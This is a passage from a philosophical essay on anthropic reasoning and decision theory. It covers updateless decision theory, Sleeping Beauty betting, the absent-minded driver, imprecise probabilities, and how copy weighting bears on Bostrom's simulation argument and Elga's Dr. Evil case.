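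Dai's later post *Towards a New Decision Theory* develops this into what is now known as updateless decision theory. The agent is a program, and its memories and perceptions are the program's input. Possible worlds are programs too, and some of them run the agent's program on that input, perhaps many times. For each output it could give, the agent works out how every world would unfold if it gave that output wherever it received the input. It then gives the output with the highest expected value:

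V(π) = Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)

P(w) is still the prior over worlds, and U(w, π) is the value of world w if every copy in it follows policy π. The copy weights m_w(i) no longer appear.

The agent doesn't change P(w) when it receives evidence, but the evidence can still affect what it does, because a policy can assign different acts to different inputs. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

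*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a refined version in which the agent chooses outputs for all possible inputs together. This helps when copies have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees room number 1, another sees room number 2, and they win only if they press different buttons. If each works out the best button for its own number separately, they may press the same one. An agent that chooses a complete policy can assign the left button to room 1 and the right button to room 2.

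### Betting in Sleeping Beauty

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) applies a similar method to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay for it?

On Sunday, Beauty can work out what a policy of paying £x would earn. After heads, she buys one coupon and loses x. After tails, she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. If she cares about the total, the policy is worth

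½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. But if she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average gain, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than £1/2. The first price is the one we would expect from a thirder and the second the one we would expect from a halfer. In both calculations the coin's chance of heads is 1/2, and Beauty never assigns a probability to its being Monday.

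Armstrong has to explain why Beauty should still follow the policy when she wakes. He assumes that an agent can commit her future selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. But if a machine creates the Beauties after the toss, one for heads and two for tails, there is no earlier self to make the commitment. So Armstrong also assumes that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. For example, if Beauty had forgotten her life before Monday, it seems that she shouldn't pay to have those memories back while she decides about the coupon.

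The method also depends on the copies' choices being linked. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents could make, and calls it self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, two identical Beauties who believe they will choose alike will do so. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because they would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected value using the ordinary chances.

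This can work even when the agents differ slightly. Suppose each Beauty has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's color enough to value it at an extra 5 pence, and both want the money for a shared cause. They can still rely on choosing alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above that. When agents differ more, they may disagree about how to share the gains, and Armstrong doesn't say how they should settle this.

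### Total or average?

Return to the refuse-or-comply case in which the simulated copies exist only if a fair coin lands tails. If everybody refuses, the original gets 100 however the coin lands. If everybody complies, nobody gets anything after heads, and the simulated copies get 990 between them after tails. The best policy depends on what the agent values:

| What the agent values | Refuse | Comply |
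|---|---|---|
| The total of all rewards | 100 | 495 |
| The average reward | 50.5 | 4.95 |
| The original's reward | 100 | 0 |
| The reward of the worst-off copy | 50 | 0 |

An agent that values the average reward gets the same figures as self-sampling. An agent that values the total gets the self-indication figures multiplied by 50.5, the expected number of copies. The dispute about credence therefore becomes one about how to add up rewards. Two agents can both give tails a probability of 1/2 and still choose differently, because they disagree about whether having more winners makes a world better.

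The goal in the last row, like the preference for an equal split in Price's example of the seven children, doesn't correspond to any set of copy weights, but an agent can still use it to rank policies.

Some problems with self-sampling now become problems about values. Twelve bystanders with nothing at stake were enough to make a self-sampling agent comply, and they also make an agent comply if it values the average over everybody. Armstrong finds that bystanders affect Beauty's bets too. If she averages over her selves and Ω other people, the most she should pay is £2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which rises from £0.50 with no other people to about £0.65 with ten, and approaches £2/3 as Ω grows. It is less strange for an agent's choice to depend on whom it cares about than for bystanders to change the probability that a coin landed tails.

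A version of the doomsday argument also holds as a fact about preferences. Armstrong imagines an event X that would ensure humanity's survival, and an unrelated, equally likely event Y. Someone who values average welfare chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. Suppose each event has a probability of 1/2, and the human population will be 100 quadrillion with X but only 100 billion without it. The Y coupon is worth about 500,000 times as much to this person, because it sometimes pays when the population is small, and a pound raises a small population's average more. This person is no more pessimistic about survival than someone who values total welfare.

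### What does a selfish copy want?

Copies with total or average goals all rank outcomes the same way, but selfish copies don't. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries.

To see what selfishness implies for the coupon, Armstrong gives the copies names. If the coin lands heads, a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chances, and if it lands tails, it creates both. They are identical apart from their names. There are two ways for Beauty to be selfish:

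- If she is *physically* selfish, she cares only about the person with her body. A world with only Snow White in it is worth 0 to her, so her expected gain is ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she should pay up to £2/3.
- If she is *psychologically* selfish, she also cares about Snow White in the world where Snow White is the only one, since that person has her mind. Her expected gain is ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she should pay up to £1/2.

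In ordinary life these attitudes lead to the same choices, so we can't use our everyday idea of selfishness to choose between them here. Armstrong thinks we should work out what counts as the same person from an agent's preferences, not the reverse. He also doubts that selfishness is stable, since agents who could redefine it would have a motive to do so.

The distinction affects Armstrong's treatment of the presumptuous philosopher, who is almost certain that the universe with more observers is the real one. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, because he gets only one prize however many copies win with him, but this is true only if he is psychologically selfish. If he is physically selfish, he doesn't care about small universes that contain a copy of him but not his own body, so he should bet as heavily on the larger universe as someone who values the total.

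In Armstrong's example, Beauty and Snow White make the same profit after tails, so neither needs to know who she is to work out her own gain. But in the refuse-or-comply case, the original wants every copy to refuse, while each simulated copy wants every copy to comply. A copy that cares only about its own reward and doesn't know which copy it is can't rank the two policies without weighting the possibilities that it is the original or a simulated copy.

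Let p be the weight the agent gives to being the original instead of one of the 99 simulated copies. If the agent is physically selfish, refusing is worth 100p and complying is worth 5(1 − p), because a simulated copy has a reward only after tails. It should refuse if p is above 1/21, so it should comply if it weights the original and each simulated copy equally, but refuse if it gives the original 100 times the weight of each simulated copy. If the agent is psychologically selfish, refusing is worth 50 + 50p and complying is worth 5(1 − p), so it should refuse whatever p is. An agent that chooses a policy therefore doesn't need copy weights when its copies share a goal, but it may still need them when each copy wants its own reward.

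### Does this only move the problem?

In *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai writes that updateless decision theory "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems", where anthropic reasoning means reasoning from facts about one's own existence. He illustrates this with his own version of the presumptuous philosopher's case, in which an experiment that would decide between the two theories costs a dollar. If people skip the experiment and wrongly assume the theory with more observers, they will build a power plant that blows up and kills someone.

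Everybody in the same position makes the same choice, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each in the larger universe for every person it kills in the smaller one. Dai compares this to asking whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye. One commenter would pay for the experiment and concludes that they must implicitly reject self-indication. But someone who accepts self-indication could still pay if they deny that small savings ever add up to a death, so the commenter's choice counts against self-indication only if the savings do add up.

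Another commenter objects that the theory leaves everything to an unspecified "preference". *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* argues that what you expect to experience after someone copies you is a matter of how you trade off your successors' rewards. In a discussion of that post, a commenter makes a similar complaint, finding it ironic that Dai invented the theory to understand anthropic reasoning when it "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". Most people know that they would like some chocolate, but under the theory they must also decide whether the world is better if an additional copy of them gets a slightly inferior piece. Dai replies that he had said openly that he was converting the problem into one of ethics.

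The commenter thinks some of these questions must have factual answers, because anyone who goes through many copying experiments will observe some frequency of results. Dai answers with an example in which experimenters start each round with a person labeled A and make two copies, B and C. Before learning their labels, all three guess whether they are A. The experimenters then make a further copy of each and give that copy cake if the guess was right. At the end of the round, they delete everyone except A. The survivor always remembers having been A, but guessing "not A" is better in every round because it provides cake for two people instead of one.

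The commenter calls it cheating to delete observers to change the frequency. If someone shows you a coin toss and kills you whenever it lands heads, the survivors remember only tails, though you should surely have expected heads half the time. This is a fair reply to Dai's example, but it also weakens the appeal to frequencies, because we have to decide whose memories to collect and how to combine them before there is any frequency to observe.

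The complaint that the theory hides the problem seems partly right, because valuing the total amounts to caring about every copy equally. But the conversion helps an agent that cares about something besides its copies' rewards, such as the family in Dai's mad scientist example.

An agent with a goal may still have to count copies. If the 99 simulated copies are identical runs of one program and the agent counts their reward only once, complying has an expected total of 5 instead of 495, so the agent should refuse. A commenter on *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* distinguishes not knowing which copy one is from the harder problem of a world where the copies aren't already marked out. Armstrong says the method still works for infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded, but the total of infinitely many rewards is usually unbounded.

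### The absent-minded driver

The same commenter suggests using a one-player game with imperfect information to model an agent's uncertainty about which copy it is. Game theorists had already studied such games, and the best-known one has only one reward, so the player doesn't have to add up rewards.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He is like an agent with two copies, one at each exit, except that the second copy acts only if the first continues.

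If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. But he can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would be worth 1.25.

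Piccione and Rubinstein first suppose that the driver can't randomize and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reconsiders. His plan takes him past both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth only 1. He always knew he would reach an exit, so he has learned nothing new, yet he now wants to abandon his plan.

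Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on arrival he should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%, confident that he is at the first. Let α be this confidence. If he now picks a new p, and will use it at the second exit too if he hasn't reached it yet, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

With α at 0.6, the best p is 1/3, so he wants to continue only half as often as he planned. The only p he wouldn't want to change on arrival is 4/9, but that plan has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19.

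In this calculation, the driver assumes that his new choice will control what he does at a later exit but not what he did at an earlier one. If he is at the second exit, he passed the first under the old plan. Yet he would have reasoned the same way there and might have turned off. Piccione and Rubinstein also note that expected-value reasoning normally treats the state of the world as independent of the act, whereas whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he does at exits.

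### When reasoning at the exit agrees with the plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit discussions with Aumann, show how the two can agree. At an exit, the driver should take his behavior at the other exit as fixed by the plan, and consider changing only what he does now. If he is 60% confident that he is at the first exit, then:

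- exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. They are equal only if his confidence is exactly 60%. The driver can therefore work out suitable copy weights from the best plan, although he didn't need them to find it.

The agreement would not hold under a different rule for his beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein consider dividing the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits he reaches on it, much as a halfer divides the probability of tails between Monday and Tuesday. He would then be 2/3 confident of being at the first exit. Exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue for certain.

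But a driver with these beliefs can still follow the best plan if he reasons differently about his acts. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause, whereas in evidential decision theory it considers what its act would be evidence for, including what its copies do. An evidential driver treats his choice of p as evidence of what he does at both exits. With halfer-like beliefs, he values each p at 4p − 3p², just as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3. With thirder-like beliefs, he would choose about 0.53. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) examines the two successful pairings, thirder-like beliefs with causal reasoning and halfer-like beliefs with evidential reasoning, as alternatives to finding the best plan in advance.

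The same pattern appears in Beauty's bets. If she cares about the total, the most she would pay for a coupon is:

| | Causal reasoning | Evidential reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | £2/3 | £4/5 |
| Halfer | £1/2 | £2/3 |

The best policy is to pay up to £2/3. An evidential thirder pays too much because she counts tails twice, once by thinking it more likely and again by counting both coupons. A causal halfer gives tails too little weight. In a case from Piccione and Rubinstein with the same structure, she is offered a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She accepts each time she wakes, because the bet seems to be worth 5 cents. But after tails she loses twice, so always accepting loses 45 cents on average.

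Conitzer (2017) proves in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a causal thirder always follows the best advance plan in games where the payoffs from each awakening add up, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Switching to evidential reasoning doesn't always fix this, because the halfer's choice may also be evidence about what she does in other, similar situations. This supports the thirder only for causal reasoners who value the total. If Beauty values the average, a causal thirder pays too much for a bet that a causal halfer prices correctly.

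Reasoning that agrees with the best plan also may not lead the agent to it. Suppose two copies each get 2 if both press the green button, 1 if both press the red one, and nothing otherwise. If they plan to press red, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so reasoning that treats the other copy's choice as fixed will never lead them to green. An agent that chooses one policy for both copies picks green. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game with imperfect recall has at least one strategy that is stable under causal reasoning, but a stable strategy isn't necessarily a good one.

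Causal reasoners can sometimes reach the best policy by changing their beliefs about which copy they are. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this possibility in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, starting from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave a second box containing $1,000. A causal reasoner would ordinarily take both boxes, since the predictor has already decided. But if the predictor works by simulating you, you may be the simulation, and leaving the second box would then cause the predictor to put in the million.

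On these figures, a causal reasoner should leave the $1,000 if they are more than about 0.1% confident of being the simulation. But this assumes that the simulation cares about what the real person wins. If it cares only about its own reward, the $1 million gives it no reason to leave the $1,000.

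## How can an agent choose when many distributions are permissible?

Choosing a policy doesn't always let a selfish copy avoid assigning weights to the copies it might be. If nothing determines those weights, the copy has to choose while many distributions are permissible. Weatherson thinks equal weighting hides this problem by treating uncertainty as if it were risk.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a probability of 1/37. We face uncertainty about whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century, because no particular probability is well supported. If the roulette player looks away as the ball lands, the chance that it is in slot 18 is already 0 or 1, but her credence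 should still be 1/37. So your situation isn't one of uncertainty just because it is already settled which copy you are. Weatherson thinks it is one because you have no good reason for any exact probability. Equal weighting produces an exact probability from ignorance alone, which he thinks breaks the rule of "garbage in, garbage out".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) similarly contrasts two coins. You have seen a hundred tosses of one, about half of them heads, and no tosses of the other. Assigning heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins leaves out how much more you know about the first. An agent knows as little about its copies as you know about the untested coin, and it can't run trials to learn more.

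### One distribution or all of them?

The claim that no distribution is privileged has two readings. On the first, Adlam's, each agent may adopt any single distribution and maximize expected value with it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, but notes that this doesn't imply that only one set of exact probabilities is permissible.

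On the second reading, an agent that adopted a single distribution would claim more than it knows, so it should keep all the permissible ones. Philosophers represent such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia compares to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The agent is more confident of one thing than of another only if every member is. When it learns something, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

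Weatherson prefers the second reading. He thinks the agent should treat two copies alike if they are alike. Equal weighting, at exactly 0.5 each, is the narrowest way to do this, but the agent can also give each copy the same range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

### Three rules for acting on a set

Suppose that in the refuse-or-comply case the set contains every distribution on which the original weighs between 0.01 and 0.5 and the simulated copies share the rest equally. As before, refusing is worth 100p and complying 10(1 − p), where p is the original's weight. An agent could follow any of these rules:

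- Prefer one act to another only if every distribution in the set gives it a higher expected value.
- Find each act's lowest expected value over the set, and choose the act for which this is highest. This rule is called maximin.
- For each act and each distribution, find how far the act falls short of the best act on that distribution. This shortfall is the act's regret. Choose the act whose greatest regret is smallest.

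Expected values and regrets are most extreme at the two ends of the range:

| | Value if p = 0.01 | Value if p = 0.5 | Worst value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 50 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Comply | 9.9 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

The first rule does not settle the choice, because distributions below 1/11 favor complying and those above it favor refusing. Maximin favors complying, and the regret rule favors refusing.

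Maximin can explain a common pattern of choices that no single distribution can. In a case from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. Maximin allows both because it compares the lowest probability of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

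But maximin depends only on the worst case. If the original got 499 instead of 100 for refusing, the worst-case value of refusing would be 4.99. Under maximin the agent should still comply, even though refusing would be worth about 250 at the top of the range.

The regret rule has a different weakness, since an option the agent rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent can also gamble, which takes 200 from the original and gives each simulated copy 60. If p is 0.01, gambling is worth 57.4, so the greatest regret of refusing rises to 56.4, while the greatest regret of complying rises only to 47.5. The greatest regret of gambling is 120. Under the rule, the agent should now comply, although it should have refused without the gamble.

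With more than two acts, the first rule also needs to be stated more exactly. Chandler distinguishes two versions in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Under E-admissibility, an act is permissible if at least one distribution in the set ranks it at least as high as every alternative. Under maximality, an act is permissible if, for each alternative, some distribution in the set ranks the act at least as high, and the distribution can differ from one alternative to the next. If stalling were worth 9 to every copy, it would beat refusing when p is below 0.09 and complying when p is above 0.1. But it would never be the best of the three, since either refusing or complying is always worth at least 9.09. So maximality permits stalling and E-admissibility doesn't. Maximin requires stalling, because its worst value, 9, is the highest of the three.

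### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that an agent with a set of probabilities can throw away a certain gain. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You know that somebody will offer you two bets, one right after the other, and that you won't change your mind about H in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

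Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. If you have a single probability for H, you should accept A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so you should always accept at least one of them. But if your probabilities for H run from 10% to 80%, some of them favor each bet and others oppose it. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility then seems to let you reject A and then reject B, leaving you with nothing.

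The same can happen with copy weights. Suppose bet A costs the original 70 and pays each simulated copy 20, while bet B pays the original 80 and costs each simulated copy 10. Bet A is worth accepting if p is below about 0.22, and bet B if p is above about 0.11. If every p from 0.01 to 0.5 is permissible, both bets are optional, but a copy that rejects both gives up a certain gain of 10, whether it is the original or simulated.

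One repair is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If your probability that a stranger will pull toothpaste out of a bag runs from 10% to 80%, you would have to value a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45, even though evidence too vague to support an exact probability shouldn't support an exact price. This also counts against the regret rule in the refuse-or-comply case, because with only those two acts the rule always gives the same answer as the midpoint, here 0.255.

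Elga also considers letting the first choice constrain the second, so that an agent who rejects A should plan to accept B and stick to that plan. He objects that Sally, who cares only about money, would win or lose the same amounts on B if nobody had ever offered her A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other. He finds a basic rule against breaking plans as implausible as the superstition against breaking mirrors.

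### Replies to Elga

Elga originally claimed that maximin fails too, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose your range for H is again 10% to 80%. If you accept A, accepting B as well guarantees $5, while rejecting B could leave you with an expected loss of $5, so you will accept B. If you reject A, accepting B could mean an expected loss of $7.50, so you will reject B and end with nothing. You can foresee this, so you should accept A.

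Sahlin and Weirich also defend maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. Chandler proves that an agent who meets certain conditions and follows maximin will never reject both bets, whatever the range. E-admissibility and maximality can still permit rejecting both under the same conditions. One condition is that the agent remembers whether it accepted the first bet, so the proof doesn't cover someone like Sleeping Beauty, who might be offered bet A on Monday and bet B on Tuesday with no memory of Monday.

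Elga points out that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. His coma case, where a coin with a 10% chance of heads decides whether Al or his duplicate wakes, can illustrate this. Suppose that, if both woke, Al's credence in being Al would range from 0.2 to 0.8. When only one wakes, updating every distribution in the set spreads the probability of heads from exactly 10% to a range of about 3% to 31%. Now suppose he must choose between $100 for his family if the coin landed heads and $5 for them however it landed. The night before, Al values the first option at $10, but he knows that whoever wakes will take the $5, because the first option's lowest expected value will then be about $2.70. Under maximin, Al should therefore pay up to $5 to make the choice before he goes to sleep.

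Weatherson defends this kind of spreading, known as dilation, with an example about a horse race. Mack rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses, is exactly 1/6 confident that he rolled a 2. Then she hears a party next door and realizes that Mack has won. He rolled a 2 only if horse 2 won, so her confidence about the die should now be as vague as her confidence about the horse. This seems right, and it makes dilation less strange. But Al can still see the night before that the morning's choice will be worse by his present standards.

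A more direct reply is that rejecting both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Elga admits to having no further argument that a rational agent must accept at least one bet, and asks readers to imagine someone who rejects both and agree that something has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if no decision rule worked well, sets of distributions could still represent beliefs correctly. Goods that we can't rank against each other cause the same trouble in sequences of choices, but that doesn't show that we can rank all goods.

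Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) offers another rule in answer to Elga. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument that this rule handles a version of Ellsberg's choices poorly.

An agent that chooses policies can avoid this problem in another way. Accepting both bets on copy weights gives every copy 10 and rejecting both gives every copy 0, so accepting both has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The first of the three rules, applied to whole policies, therefore forbids rejecting both but leaves open whether to refuse or comply. Elga would reasonably ask why the agent should stick to its policy when the second bet arrives, but anyone who accepts updateless decision theory already thinks that an agent should follow the best policy.

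### What sets the limits?

None of these replies explains why the original's weight should run from 0.01 to 0.5. Small changes to the limits can reverse the choice:

| Range for the original's weight | Every distribution agrees | Maximin | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | Silent | Comply | Refuse |
| 0.06 to 0.5 | Silent | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | Silent | Comply | Comply |
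| 0.10 to 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that couldn't justify an exact weight now has to justify two exact limits. It could be unsure about the limits too, and use a set of sets of distributions. Or it could spread probability over the distributions in the set and take the average, but that gives a single distribution again. The Stanford Encyclopedia's practical answer to this regress is that a model of belief should be only as complex as its use requires, just as we can ignore the moon's gravity when we aim a cannon. This works when the choice doesn't depend on the exact limits, but in the refuse-or-comply case, an agent that uses maximin has to know whether the lower limit is 0.04 or 0.06.

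Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggest rating each distribution for reliability and using only those that are reliable enough. A forecaster's track record might support such ratings, but copy weights have no track record. Even with ratings, someone would have to choose the minimum reliability.

Treating the copies alike doesn't fix the limits either. For more than two copies, Weatherson requires that swapping the copies in any distribution in the set gives a distribution that is also in the set. The range of 0.01 to 0.5 fails this test because it includes weights for the original above an equal share but none below. If one distribution gives the original half the weight, another must give simulated copy 57 half the weight and leave the original about 0.005. The corrected range is 0.005 to 0.5, on which maximin still favors complying and the regret rule still favors refusing. The set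 containing only equal weights and the set of all possible distributions also pass the test.

If consistency is the only constraint on copy weights, as Adlam holds, the set of all distributions seems the natural choice, since any narrower set would need a reason for leaving some distributions out. But an agent that starts from this set can hardly learn which copy it is. Suppose each copy sees a light that indicates whether it is the original and is right 90% of the time, and the light says "original". If the agent's probabilities of being the original ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 before it saw the light, they now range from about 0.08 to 0.9. If they ranged from 0 to 1, the range stays the same however many such lights the agent sees, because the set includes distributions extreme enough to outweigh any amount of this evidence.

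If the set contains every distribution, an act's worst expected value is the lowest reward any copy gets from it. In the refuse-or-comply case this is 0 for both acts, so maximin ranks them equally. The greatest regret is 10 for refusing and 100 for complying, so refusing is better under the regret rule. The result is the same with one simulated copy or a billion, because these regrets depend only on what each kind of copy could gain.

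## Which arguments fail if no distribution is privileged?

Several well-known arguments draw conclusions about what a person should believe or do by averaging over copies of that person. If no distribution over copies is privileged, each of these arguments has a premise that a rational person can reject. Whether rejecting it changes the conclusion depends on how much the weights on the copies must change to reverse it. A factor of ten was enough in the refuse-or-comply case, but some conclusions hold even when the weights change by a factor of billions.

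### Are you probably simulated?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls a civilization "posthuman" if it has most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. Such a civilization could run ancestor-simulations, which recreate the whole mental history of humankind. The argument goes as follows:

1. A computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail would be conscious.
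2. A posthuman civilization could run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations.
3. So at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilizations like ours become posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations, or almost all minds with experiences like ours are simulated.
4. If a fraction x of such minds are simulated, and you have no information about which kind yours is, you should be x confident that you are simulated.
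5. So if the third possibility is true, you are almost certainly simulated.

Premise 4, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle, introduces the copy weights. Premises 1 to 3 only concern what exists. Bostrom's abstract states the third possibility as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", while the paper's conclusion first states it as a claim about the fraction of people who are simulated. Someone who rejects premise 4 can still accept the claim about the fraction.

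To see how far the weights can move, let n be the number of simulated minds for each unsimulated one. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating all of human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. Such a computer could therefore run a million histories a second, or about 3 × 10¹³ in a year. If one civilization in a thousand ran one for a year, and the rest ran none, n would be about 30 billion.

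Suppose each unsimulated mind has r times the weight of each simulated one. Your credence that you are simulated is then n/(n + r), which is below one half only if r is more than 30 billion. That ratio is extreme, but probabilistic consistency doesn't rule it out. If addresses set the weights, a 35-bit difference in their lengths would be enough, and nobody knows the lengths that accurately. Someone could also give all the simulated minds a fixed combined share, such as 10%, in which case their number wouldn't matter.

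One of Bostrom's three defenses of premise 4 is an analogy. If x% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be x% confident that you carry it. This seems right, but Adlam considers it only superficial self-location, unlike the question of whether you are simulated, because each person got their genes by inheritance. Another defense is that if everybody bet on being simulated, almost everybody would win. Like Bostrom's dungeon argument, this counts every winner equally.

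In the third defense, Bostrom imagines the simulated fraction rising from 98% to 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999%. Since you would be certain of being simulated if everybody were, he finds it plausible that your confidence should approach certainty in a matching way. But your confidence approaches certainty under any fixed ratio of weights. If an unsimulated mind gets a hundred times the weight of a simulated one, your confidence in the four cases should be about 33%, 50%, 91% and 99.99%. The defense counts against someone who stays confident of being unsimulated whatever the fraction, but not against unequal weights.

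Adlam concludes that you may be confident either that you are simulated or that you are not, so the argument "by itself does not establish very much". Bostrom also applies premise 4 to minds whose experiences differ from yours, where the uncertainty isn't purely self-locating. Adlam replies that the ratio matters less there, because you can ask directly whether experiences like yours are compatible with being simulated. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), similarly argues that you should base your credence that you have some property on particular information about whether you have it, rather than on the proportion of people who do. Bostrom can answer that premise 4 covers only people without such information, but then its defenders have to show that we lack it.

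Equal weighting also supports Bostrom's claim about simulations that might contain only one conscious person, surrounded by "shadow-people" simulated just well enough to fool that person. He says you shouldn't think you are in one of these unless they are far more common than full ancestor-simulations. They would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people were in them. Someone who may choose any weights has no such reason to dismiss the possibility.

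### Doubts about which simulations exist

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, restates Bostrom's reasoning as an inequality. If H1, H2 and H3 are the three possibilities in premise 3, in order, then

Cr(simulated) ≥ Cr(simulated | H3) × (1 − Cr(H1 or H2))

The first factor on the right depends on the copy weights, and the second on how probable you think the different kinds of world are. Bostrom suggests dividing credence about evenly among the three possibilities. With equal copy weights, your credence that you are simulated is then at least about 1/3. If your weights make the first factor 1/2, the lower limit falls to 1/6. If you are 99.9% confident that almost no civilization runs such simulations, the limit falls to 0.1% even with equal weights.

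Applying self-indication to an even prior would instead multiply the probability of the third possibility by roughly n, making you nearly certain that you are simulated. So even people who agree about the weights within each world can disagree about the conclusion.

Birch's own objection is that premise 2 relies on scientific evidence about what computers can do, while premise 4 assumes that we have no good evidence that we are physical people with real hands. Birch sees no reason to trust the first kind of evidence more than the second. If we are simulated, the computers we study may be a poor guide to the ones running the simulation, which may obey different physical laws.

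One could retreat to the weaker claim that if we are not simulated, one of the three possibilities is true. Birch argues that premise 4 no longer applies to this claim. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, but you know that only people without it reliably hear the true figure. It is then unclear how confident you should be that you carry it, and you need not be at least 60% confident.

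Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, replies that simulated people would have real hands, made of bits at the most basic level. This answers the example about hands but not the worry about computers, because a person made of bits could know all about their own hands and still know little about the machine outside. Their prior over worlds would therefore be incomplete, and weighting copies equally wouldn't complete it.

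### Should Dr. Evil surrender?

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil could respond to the Philosophy Defense Force in two ways. He could reason that he may be the duplicate, and that his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Or, before the message arrives, he could resolve to remain certain that he is Dr. Evil. The duplicate would be equally certain and would be tortured for it, but that would be "tough luck for him". Elga accepts only the first line of reasoning, which has these steps:

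1. The duplicate has the same experiences as Dr. Evil and will be tortured unless he surrenders.
2. Whoever reads the message should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate.
3. Torture would be worse for the duplicate than surrendering would be for Dr. Evil.
4. So whoever reads the message should surrender.

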